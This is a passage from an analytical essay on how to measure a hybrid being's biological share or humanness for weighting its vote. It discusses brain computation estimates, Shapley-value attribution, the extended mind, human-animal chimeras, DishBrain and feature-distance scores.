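Most translations start with synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Carlsmith quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who multiplies $10^{11}$ neurons by $10^4$ connections each and by about one firing per second. If every signal that reaches a synapse counts as one operation, the brain performs $10^{15}$ operations per second. The inventor Ray Kurzweil once allowed 1,000 calculations per signal, to cover interactions inside the neuron's branches, and got $10^{19}$.

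Carlsmith reviewed such estimates, consulted more than 30 experts, and found $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ plausible. Carlsmith thinks $10^{15}$ is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than $10^{21}$.

Carlsmith wanted to know how much computing power would be enough to do what the brain does, so these figures don't measure substrate share. He explains the difference between "enough" and "equivalent" with an old steel bridge. An engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough to build another bridge that does the same job. But asking how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to, which is the kind of comparison $s$ requires, seems ill-posed until somebody says what the comparison is for.

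Later work hasn't narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses $10^{16}$ but says the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer". *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates $8.6 \times 10^{16}$ to $1.72 \times 10^{18}$ by one method and $6.24 \times 10^{18}$ by another. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware needs of brain emulation "radically uncertain" and cite a range from $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$, because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation must include.

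| Brain's operations per second | Where the figure comes from | Brain's share |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | Low end of Carlsmith's range | 0.09 |
| $10^{15}$ | Carlsmith's best guess | 0.91 |
| $10^{16}$ | *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 0.99 |
| $10^{17}$ | High end of Carlsmith's range | 0.999 |
| $6.24 \times 10^{18}$ | *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 0.99998 |

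The implant already does more than nine tenths of the woman's thinking if the lowest of these estimates is right, but it would have to be 62,400 times as powerful to do half if the highest is right.

The estimates disagree partly because some measure capacity and others measure use. The range from $8.6 \times 10^{16}$ to $1.72 \times 10^{18}$ comes from multiplying 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations each and by 1,000 to 2,000 firings per second, the fastest a neuron could fire given the time it needs to recover. Real neurons fire much less often. With an average of 5 firings per second, which one of the estimates in Carlsmith's review uses, the same multiplication gives roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ to $4 \times 10^{15}$, well inside Carlsmith's range.

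The implant's figure has the same ambiguity. If $10^{14}$ is its top speed and the woman uses a tenth of that on average, $A$ falls to $10^{13}$ and, with the brain at $10^{15}$, her share rises from 0.91 to 0.99. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, notes that any count of cognitive work depends heavily on estimates of how much of the hardware's capacity is in use. A fair comparison would at least use averages for both brain and implant, or maximums for both. Averages seem better, since $s$ is about the thinking a being does rather than what it could do, but the designer then has to choose a period to average over. That choice affects the result, since her share would be 1 during any hour when the implant was off.

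Even the number of operations actually used depends on how the software is written. One way to simulate a brain, as Zanichelli and colleagues explain, is to update every neuron and synapse about every 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not anything has happened to it. Another is to update a synapse only when a signal arrives, which can cut the number of operations by orders of magnitude. Suppose the implant's engineers made that change and reduced its operations from $10^{14}$ to $10^{12}$. With the brain at $10^{15}$, the woman's share would rise from 0.91 to 0.999, even though the implant still did the same job for her.

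### Energy

Power is easier to measure than operations, and it partly reflects how much the brain and the implant are used, because an idle chip draws less power. The brain runs on about 20 watts and the implant on 50, so the brain's share is 20/70, or about 0.29.

But this measures the energy that thinking uses, so a more efficient part counts for less. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, cites Koomey's law, the trend that the energy computers need per operation halves about every 1.57 years. If the woman replaced her implant with one that did the same work on 25 watts, her share would rise to 0.44, and at 12.5 watts it would be 0.62.

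It is also unclear which energy to include. According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, about 95 percent of neural energy goes to communication and the rest to anything like arithmetic. If communication were excluded for the brain but not for the implant, the brain would be left with 1 watt and a share of 0.02. Excluding it is hard to defend, because sending signals between neurons is a large part of how brains think. Chips also use energy to move data, so a fair measure would have to separate the two uses of energy in both the brain and the implant.

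Converting energy into operations leaves the problem unsolved, because the result depends on the efficiency assumed. Sandberg warns that assuming a number of operations and then calculating their energy use "will give you any answer you want". Graphics processors at the time of writing used about a billionth of a joule per operation, so at their efficiency 20 watts would power $2 \times 10^{10}$ operations per second. Landauer's principle, which sets the least energy that an irreversible operation can use, would allow around $10^{22}$, hundreds of billions of times as many.

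### Stored information

Storage might be a better guide to what makes somebody the person they are, since memories and habits depend on what a brain retains, but the share it gives depends on the estimate of the brain's capacity. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts that capacity at about $10^{15}$ bytes, based on the number of synapses and the number of distinguishable states each can take. This equals the implant's memory, so the biological share is 0.50. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* gives $7.5 \times 10^{18}$ bytes, which would make the share 0.9999.

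Some bytes matter much more to a mind than others. If the implant held an archive of films that the woman never watched, the films would count as much as an equal number of bytes of childhood memories. The measure could instead count only the information she retrieves, but nobody knows how many bytes a person retrieves when she recognises a friend.

Storage and computation can also substitute for each other. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all its connections, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. An implant that worked this way would store less and calculate more, so the brain's share of storage would rise and its share of computation would fall.

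### Causal contribution

Neurons, operations, watts and bytes are all resources, and a part can use many of them while contributing little to what the being does, or use few and contribute a lot. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, trained a small artificial network to continue a chaotic series of numbers. One of its nodes was barely active but contributed a great deal to the output, because later stages of the network strongly transformed its weak signal.

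A natural way to find out what a part contributes is to remove it and see what changes. Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues observe that most experiments on biological systems remove one part at a time, which may mislead when parts interact or can stand in for each other. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found an example in a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. Silencing one neuron barely changed the score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection.

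They got a more coherent picture from the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people or parts that produced it. If a system's parts are switched on one at a time, in some order, each improves the performance by some amount. A part's Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders. By this measure, the neuron that had seemed unimportant was the most influential in the network.

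To state this exactly, let $v(S)$ be how well the system performs when only the parts in the set $S$ work, with $v = 0$ when none do. This is how *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* turns experiments that disable several parts into a game. If there are $n$ parts, and $P$ is the set of parts that come before part $i$ in a given order, the value of part $i$ is

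$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{all orders}} \left[ v(P \cup \{i\}) - v(P) \right]$$

The values of all the parts add up to the performance of the whole system, so they are easy to convert into shares. A part that never makes a difference gets zero, and interchangeable parts get equal values.

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced this kind of analysis for neural systems in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. They demonstrated it on a neurophysiological model and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of a nervous system. Researchers have since applied it to people with brain damage from strokes. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* treats 150 brain areas as separate parts and the rest of the brain as one more. A system of $N$ parts has $2^N$ combinations of parts, far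 too many to test when $N$ is large, so Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the values from a sample of 1,000 orderings of the parts.

A hybrid that consists of one brain and one implant has only two orders, so the brain's value is

$$\phi_{\text{brain}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, v(\text{brain}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ v(\text{both}) - v(\text{implant}) \right]$$

The Shapley value would not suit a designer who wanted $s$ to reflect how much the woman depends on her brain. Suppose that her brain and her implant can each do a task perfectly alone. Whichever is added first gets all the credit, so averaging over both orders gives each a share of 1/2, even though removing either one changes nothing. If the task needs both, whichever is added second gets all the credit. Each share is again 1/2, but removing either one now makes the task impossible.

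The result also depends on how one divides her into parts. If her implant consists of two modules that can each do the task alone, there are three interchangeable parts and the brain's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the two modules can do the task only together, the brain's share rises to 2/3, because the brain gets the credit in four of the six possible orders, all except the two in which both modules come first. Treating all the living tissue as one part and all the hardware as another would restore 1/2 in both cases. This rule is reasonable because $s$ compares materials, and it would keep the implant's internal layout from affecting her score.

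The choice of task is harder to avoid. Fakhar and colleagues point out that what counts as a contribution depends on the outcome measured. Suppose the woman's brain alone scores 0.2 in arithmetic, her implant alone 0.9, and the two together 1. Her brain's share is 0.15. If the scores for judging a friend's mood are 0.9, 0.1 and 1, its share is 0.90. To get a single $s$, somebody has to list the tasks that make up a mind and decide how much each one matters.

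Values can also be negative. If the woman's brain scores 1 alone, her implant scores 0 alone, and the implant is so distracting that together they score 0.8, then the brain's value is 0.9 and the implant's is $-0.1$. Dividing by the total of 0.8 gives the brain a share of 1.125, which is outside the range $s$ is supposed to have. Capping the brain's share at 1 would give a harmful implant the same share as one that does nothing.

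Testing a living hybrid would also be difficult, because finding $v(\text{implant})$ would require switching off the woman's brain, which keeps her breathing. If the implant can do nothing without a living body, $v(\text{implant}) = 0$ for every task, and the formula gives the brain at least half the credit however little thinking it does. A simulated body might avoid this problem, but only if it were accurate enough to show what the implant would do in a real one.

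### Enbrainment

Switching off part of a mind requires knowing which hardware it runs on. That is fairly easy for a region of the brain. In an ordinary computer, the same processor may calculate one part of a neural network now and another part a moment later, and the data can move around in memory. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, uses "enbrainment" for the stable link between parts and hardware that such a computer lacks.

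A system is enbrained to the degree that specific pieces of hardware carry out the main parts of its thinking. Each piece must keep the same role over time, must not have many very different roles, and must work mainly for that one system. A chip designed for Bitcoin mining meets the first two conditions because each circuit always does the same step of one calculation. The equipment behind the website RANDOM.ORG only generates random numbers from atmospheric noise, but it fails the third condition because it supplies them to lotteries, games and researchers.

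Shiller considers human brains fairly enbrained, though not completely. The visual cortex handles vision for years, but the cingulate cortex contributes to emotion, memory, attention and decision-making, and it is unclear to what extent each of these functions has its own circuits. Today's leading AI systems are not enbrained, since they run on general-purpose chips that switch between users and tasks. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of brains, come closer because their many small processors store their own settings in local memory and tend to keep the same roles.

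Knowing how enbrained a mind is helps to show when the other measures have something definite to measure. It does not measure biological share itself, because a neuromorphic chip could be as enbrained as a brain without containing any living cells. If the woman's implant were such a chip in her skull, a researcher could disable one piece of it and see which ability she lost. If it sent her thoughts to rented computers, a different set of machines might handle each request, so the units and watts that counted as hers would keep changing.

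An old objection to computational theories of mind is that almost any complicated object seems to run almost any program if we can match its physical states to the program's steps however we like. Searle argued that even the molecules in a wall could count as running the word processor WordStar. If that were right, there would be no fact about how many cognitive operations happen in the woman's brain and how many in her implant. Shiller suggests that enbrainment may help rule out such interpretations because it requires dedicated physical parts.

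If a mind's hardware keeps changing, it may also be hard to say whether the mind remains the same individual. The philosopher Peter Unger holds that a person survives only as long as the physical basis of their core mental capacities does. On a view like this, a mind that kept moving between processors could be a different individual at each moment, and it would be unclear whose volition a single weight applied to.

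Shiller provides no formula for enbrainment. Suppose the designer used it as a discount, counting hardware only in proportion to the share of its running time used for the woman. If she shared her implant equally with nine strangers, its 50 watts would count as 5, and her biological share would rise from 0.29 to 0.80. That makes sense if she now gets a tenth of the help from it, but it would be odd if she gets as much help as before in a tenth of the time.

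Living tissue, too, may not be dedicated to the system it runs. Shiller imagines a program that uses idle neural circuits in sleeping volunteers to run one centrally controlled algorithm, much as the SETI@home project used idle home computers to process data. If all of the algorithm's computing happened in those circuits, it would have a substrate share of 1 in every unit, even though the neurons spent most of their time serving the volunteers. A designer who wanted to deny the algorithm a full vote would have to require that the tissue be dedicated to it as well as living.

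## Which parts belong to the being, and which tissue counts as human?

The algorithm that uses sleeping people's neurons is hard to score because those neurons belong to other people. It is similarly unclear whether any device a person thinks with is part of that person. Biological share is the fraction of a being that is biological, so a designer has to decide which parts belong to the being before calculating it. The designer also has to decide which living cells count, since "biological" could mean a person's original brain tissue, any human cells or anything alive.

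### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers argue that a mind can include things outside the body. They compare three people who have to judge whether a shape will fit into a socket. One turns the shape in her head, another can press a button to turn it on a computer screen, and the third has a brain implant that turns it as fast as the computer would. Clark and Chalmers think the implant's work is clearly thinking, and the only difference they see between the implant and the screen is that the screen is outside the skull. Tetris players already think by turning pieces on a screen. Turning a piece with the button takes about 300 milliseconds, compared with about 1,000 in the head, and players do it partly to find out whether the piece fits.

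Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks in his notebook, finds that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and goes there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers hold that the same is true of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They list four features of the case:

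1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically trusts what he finds.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers consider the first three conditions crucial and are less sure of the fourth, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. Access doesn't have to be perfect. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, but Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep either, and she still has her beliefs.

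The main objection is that relying on something doesn't make it part of you. A diver can't breathe underwater without a tank, but nobody thinks the tank is part of her body. Critics add that the words in a notebook mean something only because people read them that way, whereas a memory needs no reader. Clark and Chalmers anticipate the complaint that Otto has to look at his notebook, and reply that it begs the question by assuming the notebook is outside him. That reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the notebook is inside him. Settling the matter would require explaining what makes a process mental.

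The philosopher Brie Gertler divides the argument into a part about processing and a part about beliefs, and finds the second more contentious. Biological share depends mostly on the part about processing. A notebook performs no operations, so Otto's brain would still do all his processing even if the notebook were part of his mind. Its 300 full pages would hold less than a megabyte, which is negligible next to a brain's estimated $10^{15}$ bytes. The result is very different when the external part is a computer.

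### Where one hybrid ends

Suppose the woman with the implant starts renting $10^{16}$ operations per second from a data centre, which the implant contacts by radio. Her brain performs $10^{15}$ operations per second and the implant performs $10^{14}$. The table shows her brain's share under three possible boundaries, first with the implant's processor inside her skull and then under the skin of her chest.

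| What counts as part of her | Processor in skull | Processor in chest |
|---|---|---|
| Everything inside the skull | 0.91 | 1 |
| All permanently attached devices | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Everything she reliably uses | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The skull is the easiest boundary to check, but it makes her score depend on where a surgeon puts the processor. Counting all permanently attached devices avoids this but leaves borderline cases, such as a processor that a magnet holds to her scalp and that comes off at night. Clark and Chalmers imagine modules that people could plug into their brains for extra short-term memory. In their view, what a module does while it is plugged in is as much a part of thinking as if it had always been there.

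The third boundary is the closest to Clark and Chalmers's own view. Under it, the rented computers cut the brain's share from 0.91 to about 0.09, but they count only if, among other conditions, the woman accepts their answers automatically. If she checks every answer before believing it, her share goes back to 0.91. With $w = s$, her vote would then be ten times as large as that of a woman who had identical hardware and trusted it.

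Losing the connection in a tunnel wouldn't restore her share, because occasional gaps don't matter. Frequent gaps might matter, and Clark and Chalmers accept that there may be no definite answer in intermediate cases. A designer could make the cut-off less abrupt by averaging over time. If she used the rented computers for one hour a day, they would average about $4.2 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second and her brain's share would be 0.66. But the designer would still need a boundary, because the rented computers belong in the average only if they can be part of her.

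The third boundary could also lower the scores of people without implants. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail their conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. An AI model might now meet those conditions for a person who consults it all day and believes its answers. If the model used $10^{16}$ operations per second on that person's behalf, they would score 0.09 even with an ordinary brain.

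Other people might also count as parts of the being. Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why one partner in a very close couple couldn't store some of the other's beliefs, and suggest a secretary or an accountant might do the same. A partner's neurons are living tissue, so including them would raise $B$, and the same neurons would count towards two people.

Theories of personal identity disagree about whether a person could survive without her brain. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) describe an imaginary product called Merge, which gradually transfers all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. According to a view they call brain-based materialism, a person is essentially her brain and body, so a customer who replaced her brain with hardware would cease to exist. According to psychological theories, she might survive if enough of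 her memories, beliefs and personality carried over.

Brain-based materialism makes the calculation pointless, even though it seems to be a good reason to count tissue. If hardware can never be part of a person, $A$ is always zero and every hybrid with a working brain scores 1. A graded share makes sense only to someone who accepts that the implant is part of the woman and still wants to count it as making her less human.

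That is an odd use of the extended mind, because its defenders usually want to give devices more protection. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with their person. Clark predicts that more and more parts of our world will share the moral status of parts of our brains, in a passage that MacKellar (2019) quotes in *Cyborg Mind*. If stealing Otto's notebook is like injuring him, it is hard to see why relying on it should reduce the weight of his vote.

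### Four meanings of "biological"

Substrate share as defined so far counts any living tissue. A mouse therefore scores 1, which is a strange result for a measure of how human a being is. One way to avoid it is to divide $B$ into human tissue, $H$, and other living tissue, $N$. Counting anything alive gives

$$s = \frac{H + N}{H + N + A}$$

and counting only human tissue gives

$$s_h = \frac{H}{H + N + A}$$

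A mouse scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Someone designing a stricter measure might count only cells that carry the person's own genes, or only the brain tissue the person grew up with.

These definitions can give different scores even to a person with no hardware. Suppose a patient has a stroke, and surgeons replace the damaged area with a graft that eventually does a tenth of her thinking.

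| What counts | Graft from her own stem cells | Graft from a human donor | Graft from a pig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tissue | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Her own cells | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Any human cells | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Any living cells | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Counting only original tissue is hard to defend, because the patient would lose a tenth of her vote for recovering from a stroke. Requiring tissue to have her own genes isn't much better, since that would count a graft from an identical twin but not one from any other sister. Whether to count only human cells or all living cells depends on why the designer wanted to count tissue. Seth's reasons favor counting all living cells, because they concern what cells do to stay alive, and a pig's neurons do that as well as a person's. Someone who thinks that belonging to the human species matters has a reason to count only human cells, although the patient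 surely still belongs to the species after a graft from a pig.

Researchers are already testing grafts of this kind in animals. In *Transcriptional code for circuit integration in the injured brain* (2026), immature human cortical cells matured in the stroke-damaged motor cortex of mice and joined its circuits, including the tract that runs from the cortex to the spinal cord. The review *Next‐Generation Strategies for Neural Repair and Regeneration* lists other transplants into the damaged brains of mice and rats, and one project that also used monkeys.

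### Neurons that play Pong

Human neurons can also function without a body. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a real counterpart of the dish of neurons among the six test beings. Its chip can stimulate the cells and record their activity. *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the system, reports about a million cells per chip.

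The researchers connected the cells to a simulation of the arcade game Pong. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells in a pattern that varied with the ball's position, and the cells' activity in other regions moved the paddle up or down. The cells received a brief, predictable pulse after a hit and four seconds of unpredictable stimulation after a miss. Kagan and colleagues predicted that the cells would change their activity to avoid the unpredictable input and so get better at the game.

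Kagan and colleagues ran 399 test sessions, of which 138 used human cells and 101 used mouse cells. The other 160 were controls: chips without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a simulated paddle that moved at random. Only the human and mouse cultures that played the game had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes of a session than in the first five. The human cells played worse than the mouse cells at first and slightly better by the end. The researchers describe the cultures as sentient, by which they mean "responsive to sensory impressions". This definition doesn't imply that the cells felt anything.

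*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compared DishBrain with AI systems that learn by trial and error. It again used both human and mouse cells, to check that the learning effects held across species. Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind DishBrain, launched a commercial version, the CL1, the same year.

If only human cells count, DishBrain's human cultures score 1 and its mouse cultures score 0, although both learned the same game and played it about equally well. If the boundary includes the computer that reads the electrodes and runs the game, the human cultures score less than 1. If a whole brain performs $10^{15}$ operations per second, a million neurons would perform about $10^{10}$ at the same rate per neuron. If the computer performed $10^{11}$, the cells' share would be about 0.1. The dish of neurons among the six test beings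 therefore scores 1 only because the computer is counted as part of its surroundings, even though the cells have no other contact with the world.

### Human tissue in rodent brains

In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022) grew organoids, small balls of brain tissue, from human stem cells and placed them in the part of newborn rats' cortex that handles touch. About two months later, scans showed grafts in 81 percent of the rats. The grafts grew ninefold over three months, and the rats had no noticeable problems with movement or memory.

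The grafts also became part of the rats' circuits. When the researchers moved a rat's whiskers, about 54 percent of the human neurons they recorded became more active. In another experiment, they engineered the human neurons to fire in response to blue light. They then rewarded the rats with water for licking while blue light shone into the graft, but not while red light did. After 15 days, 89 percent of these rats had learned the difference, while none of the control rats, whose grafts were not sensitive to light, had done so.

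It is hard to say whose thinking this was, because signals from the whiskers reached the human neurons through rat cells, and the human neurons influenced the licking through more rat cells. The grafts also contained blood vessels and immune cells from the rats, so a graft would score as more human on a measure that counted only neurons than on one that counted every cell.

In a more recent Stanford experiment, discussed in *Xenocortical mice* (Farahany and Seth, 2026), researchers used mice engineered to lack about 98 percent of their own cortex and hippocampus, and filled the space with human organoids soon after birth. Three months later, in the seven mice they measured, human grafts made up 91.9 percent of the cortical tissue by volume. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition (2026) reports that human cells fill nearly half of the brain, which is compatible because this figure is a share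 of the whole brain. Both figures measure how much of the tissue is human, not how much of the thinking the human cells do.

The mice still behave much like mice. In a maze, they remembered which parts they had already explored, as ordinary mice did, while mice with no replacement cortex did not. They differed from ordinary mice in how they explored open spaces and how well they learned some associations, but Farahany and Seth find no sign of human-like abilities. The grafts' electrical activity resembled that of a human fetus in mid-pregnancy, and Farahany and Seth think these mice may have no conscious experience. They are less confident about older grafts. Some of the transplanted tissue already contains cells similar to a type that rodents lack and that researchers have linked to social and emotional processing in humans.

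The proportion of human tissue has so far been a poor guide to how human an animal's mind is. Cells from one species can also apparently do the work of another's cells. Science News's *Rat cells grew in mice brains, and helped sniff out cookies* (2024) describes mice whose brains developed partly from rat cells. But a neuron's species still affects how it develops. According to The Transmitter's *In vivo veritas*, human neurons take years to mature, compared with weeks for mouse neurons, and they mature at their usual pace even when researchers transplant them into rodents.

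Supporting cells raise the same problem. *Future think* describes an experiment in which researchers grafted human glial cells, which support neurons, into the forebrains of mice to see whether the mice would gain an advantage. A researcher whom Loike quotes in *When Does a Smart Mouse Become Human?* argues that such human cells only make the mouse's own networks more efficient, and that "it's still a mouse".

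### How people have judged mixed beings

People have been asking for over twenty years when human cells make a mouse more than a mouse. According to Matoba's Japanese-language summary of the debate, the Stanford biologist Irving Weissman was planning in 2000 to transplant human brain stem cells into mice to study human neurons in a living animal. He asked for ethical advice, and a five-person working group spent more than a year on the question. In 2002 the group concluded that he could go ahead if he followed certain guidelines.

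Henry Greely and three colleagues published a revised version of the group's report in 2007 as *Thinking About the Human Neuron Mouse*. They weighed the proportion of human neurons against the structure of the brain and the behaviour of the animal. This is sensible, because a mouse could have almost entirely human neurons and still have a tiny brain, organised like a mouse's, that made it act like a mouse. The proportion gives researchers a reason to examine the animal carefully, but its brain structure and behaviour may matter more. The mice with human cortex are close to what Weissman had in mind, and on this approach they still seem to be mice.

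*Do Chimeras Have Minds?* describes a difficulty with that conclusion, using a hypothetical colleague who wants to give a mouse an entirely human-like brain. The colleague claims both that the mouse would have only a mouse's moral status and that it would teach us a great deal about human brain diseases. But the more the brain works like a human one, the more useful it is for research and the harder it is to dismiss as a mouse's. In *Human Brain Surrogates Research*, Greely describes a similar dilemma for every substitute for a living human brain, including organoids and genetically edited animals.

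British law on embryos does use proportion, but only as a last resort. Section 4A of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, under the heading *Prohibitions in connection with genetic material not of human origin*, defines five kinds of "human admixed embryo". The first four depend on how somebody made the embryo:

- putting human genetic material into an animal egg or cell in place of its nucleus
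- combining human and animal eggs and sperm
- adding any animal DNA to a human embryo
- adding any animal cells to a human embryo

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* added the section, and its explanatory notes describe embryos of the first kind as mostly human except for their animal mitochondria. The fifth kind is any other embryo with both human and animal DNA "in which the animal DNA is not predominant". The section gives no method for measuring predominance.

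The categories treat humans and animals differently. One mouse cell is enough to make a human embryo "admixed", but a mouse embryo with one human cell isn't admixed, because its animal DNA is predominant. An embryo also either falls under the rule or doesn't. The law governs research on embryos that can't be kept for longer than 14 days, which is well before a brain forms, so it is a weak precedent for deciding how much a being's wishes should count.

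Laws in Louisiana and Arizona come closer to using substrate share. As Farahany and Seth explain, both states ban the creation of a nonhuman life form with a brain derived "wholly or predominately from human neural tissues". Both make an exception for tissue that researchers transplant after birth, which would cover the Stanford mice. Without that exception, the result would depend on whether the share was calculated for the cortex or the whole brain. Human tissue clearly predominates in the cortex of these mice, but perhaps not in the whole brain, and the laws refer to the brain.

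### What a convention can settle

MacKellar argues that it will always be difficult to say when a partly human cyborg stops being human, because nobody has defined a human being. Legislators can still choose a cut-off, just as they set a voting age without believing that anyone's judgement changes on that birthday. Such a rule could settle whether a donor's cells count as much as the patient's own, whether a graft's blood vessels count, and how to treat a processor that is taken off at night. People could accept any of several answers as long as they knew the rule in advance.

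The status of the rented computers is harder to settle this way. The woman's share would be 0.09 if a rule included them and 0.91 if it excluded them, and she could reasonably ask for the reason behind the choice. A good answer would need a theory of what makes a process part of someone's mind, and Clark and Chalmers disagree with their critics about that.

A designer who gives weight to the human cells in the Stanford mice also needs a theory of what those cells contribute to a mind. Farahany and Seth propose giving the mice a series of tests and comparing the results with those of ordinary mice. They acknowledge that no single test for consciousness works reliably across species.

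A designer who had to choose now could count human cells of any origin as human, and count devices as part of the being only if they are permanently attached. A stroke patient with donated human tissue would then keep a full vote, and so would someone who asked an AI model about everything. A person with a hearing implant would still lose a small fraction of their vote if the implant's processing counted as thinking.

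## How could similarity to a human mind be measured?

Functional similarity does not depend on what a mind is made of, so a hearing implant does not lower its owner's score unless it changes how she thinks or what she wants. But a designer who uses this measure has to describe each mind as a list of numbers and decide which differences between the lists matter. Those decisions can change a score as much as the choice of unit changes biological share.

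### From features to a score

The calculation below is an illustration made of standard statistical parts.

1. Choose some features, such as memory span, fearfulness and generosity. Measure them in the being and in the baseline humans, whom the designer also has to choose.
2. Put the features on a common scale. For each feature $j$, subtract the baseline average from the being's result and divide by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread among baseline humans. The answer, $z_j$, is how many standard deviations the being is from the average.
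3. Give each feature an importance $c_j$, so that all the importances add up to 1.
4. Combine the differences into one distance from the baseline:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_j c_j z_j^2}$$

5. Turn the distance into a score that falls as $D$ grows:

$$m = e^{-D^2/20}$$

A being that matches the average on every feature has $D = 0$ and $m = 1$. Among baseline humans the average of $D^2$ is 1. With the number 20, a person with $D = 1$ scores 0.95, the same as the unmodified adult among the six test beings. The score falls to 0.5 when $D$ is about 3.7. Without the second step the result would depend on units, because recording reaction times in milliseconds instead of seconds would multiply every difference in reaction time by 1,000.

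Suppose the woman with the implant can repeat 13 digits after hearing them once. If the baseline average is 7 and the standard deviation is 1.5, she is 4 standard deviations above average. Suppose she is also half a standard deviation less fearful and half a standard deviation more generous than average.

| Importance of memory | Importance of fearfulness | Importance of generosity | $D^2$ | $m$ |
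|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 12.85 | 0.53 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 5.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.83 | 0.91 |

With $w = m$ and the importances in the top row, she would lose almost half her vote because she has an excellent memory. Few people would want that, but memory is clearly part of psychology, so the designer needs a reason to leave it out or give it low importance.

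The choice of curve for turning distance into a score matters most for unusual beings. The formula $m = 1/(1 + D^2/19)$ also gives 0.95 at $D = 1$, and the two curves nearly agree for anyone within two standard deviations of the average. But at $D = 10$, the first curve gives 0.007 and the second gives 0.16, which is about 24 times as large a vote. We can't tell which curve is right from data about ordinary people, because they score almost the same on both.

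Dividing by the standard deviation also causes trouble when nearly everyone has a feature. Suppose one person in 10,000 cannot feel pain. If the designer records the ability as 1 or 0, its standard deviation is 0.01, so a person without it is 100 standard deviations from the average. Even if the ability is only one of a hundred equally important features, this person scores no more than 0.007. The designer could cap every difference at 3 standard deviations, and the missing ability would then barely lower the score. But with that cap, even a being at the limit on every feature would score 0.64. A steeper curve would lower this minimum, but it would also lower the scores of ordinary people.

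### Features that overlap

Many psychological features go together. If the list includes how much people worry and how badly they sleep, the formula partly counts the same trait twice. The Mahalanobis distance, named after an Indian statistician, corrects for this by asking how unusual a combination of features is among baseline humans. If $r$ is the correlation between two features, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step, then

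$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2 r z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{2(1 - r^2)}$$

Dividing by 2, the number of features, keeps the average at 1 for baseline humans. When $r = 0$, the formula gives the same answer as the earlier one with equal importances.

Suppose worry and bad sleep have a correlation of 0.8. Two people both worry 2 standard deviations more than average, but one sleeps 2 standard deviations worse than average and the other 2 standard deviations better.

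| Person | $D^2$ ignoring the correlation | $m$ | Mahalanobis $D^2$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worries and sleeps badly | 4 | 0.82 | 2.2 | 0.89 |
| Worries and sleeps well | 4 | 0.82 | 20 | 0.37 |

The correction moves the first person closer to the average, because worriers usually sleep badly. It moves the second further away, because hardly anyone worries that much and sleeps that well. The second person is unusual, but it is hard to see why sleeping well should make a worrier less human. The Mahalanobis distance measures how rare a combination is, so it can't replace a judgement about which features matter.

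### Asking experts or the public

A designer could ask other people to decide how important each feature is. The structure of Shiller and colleagues' model of consciousness might be adapted for this. The model uses 206 observable indicators, such as whether a system maintains a representation of itself, as evidence about 20 broader features, such as self-modelling. It combines perspectives on consciousness that give these features different importance. The researchers therefore asked about 30 experts to rate how plausible each perspective was, and used the ratings to weight the results.

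Their experts were judging evidence about whether a system is conscious, which is a separate question from which features it has. Experts on humanness would have no separate question of this kind to answer. Two psychologists might agree on every fact about a being and still disagree about whether humour matters more than memory.

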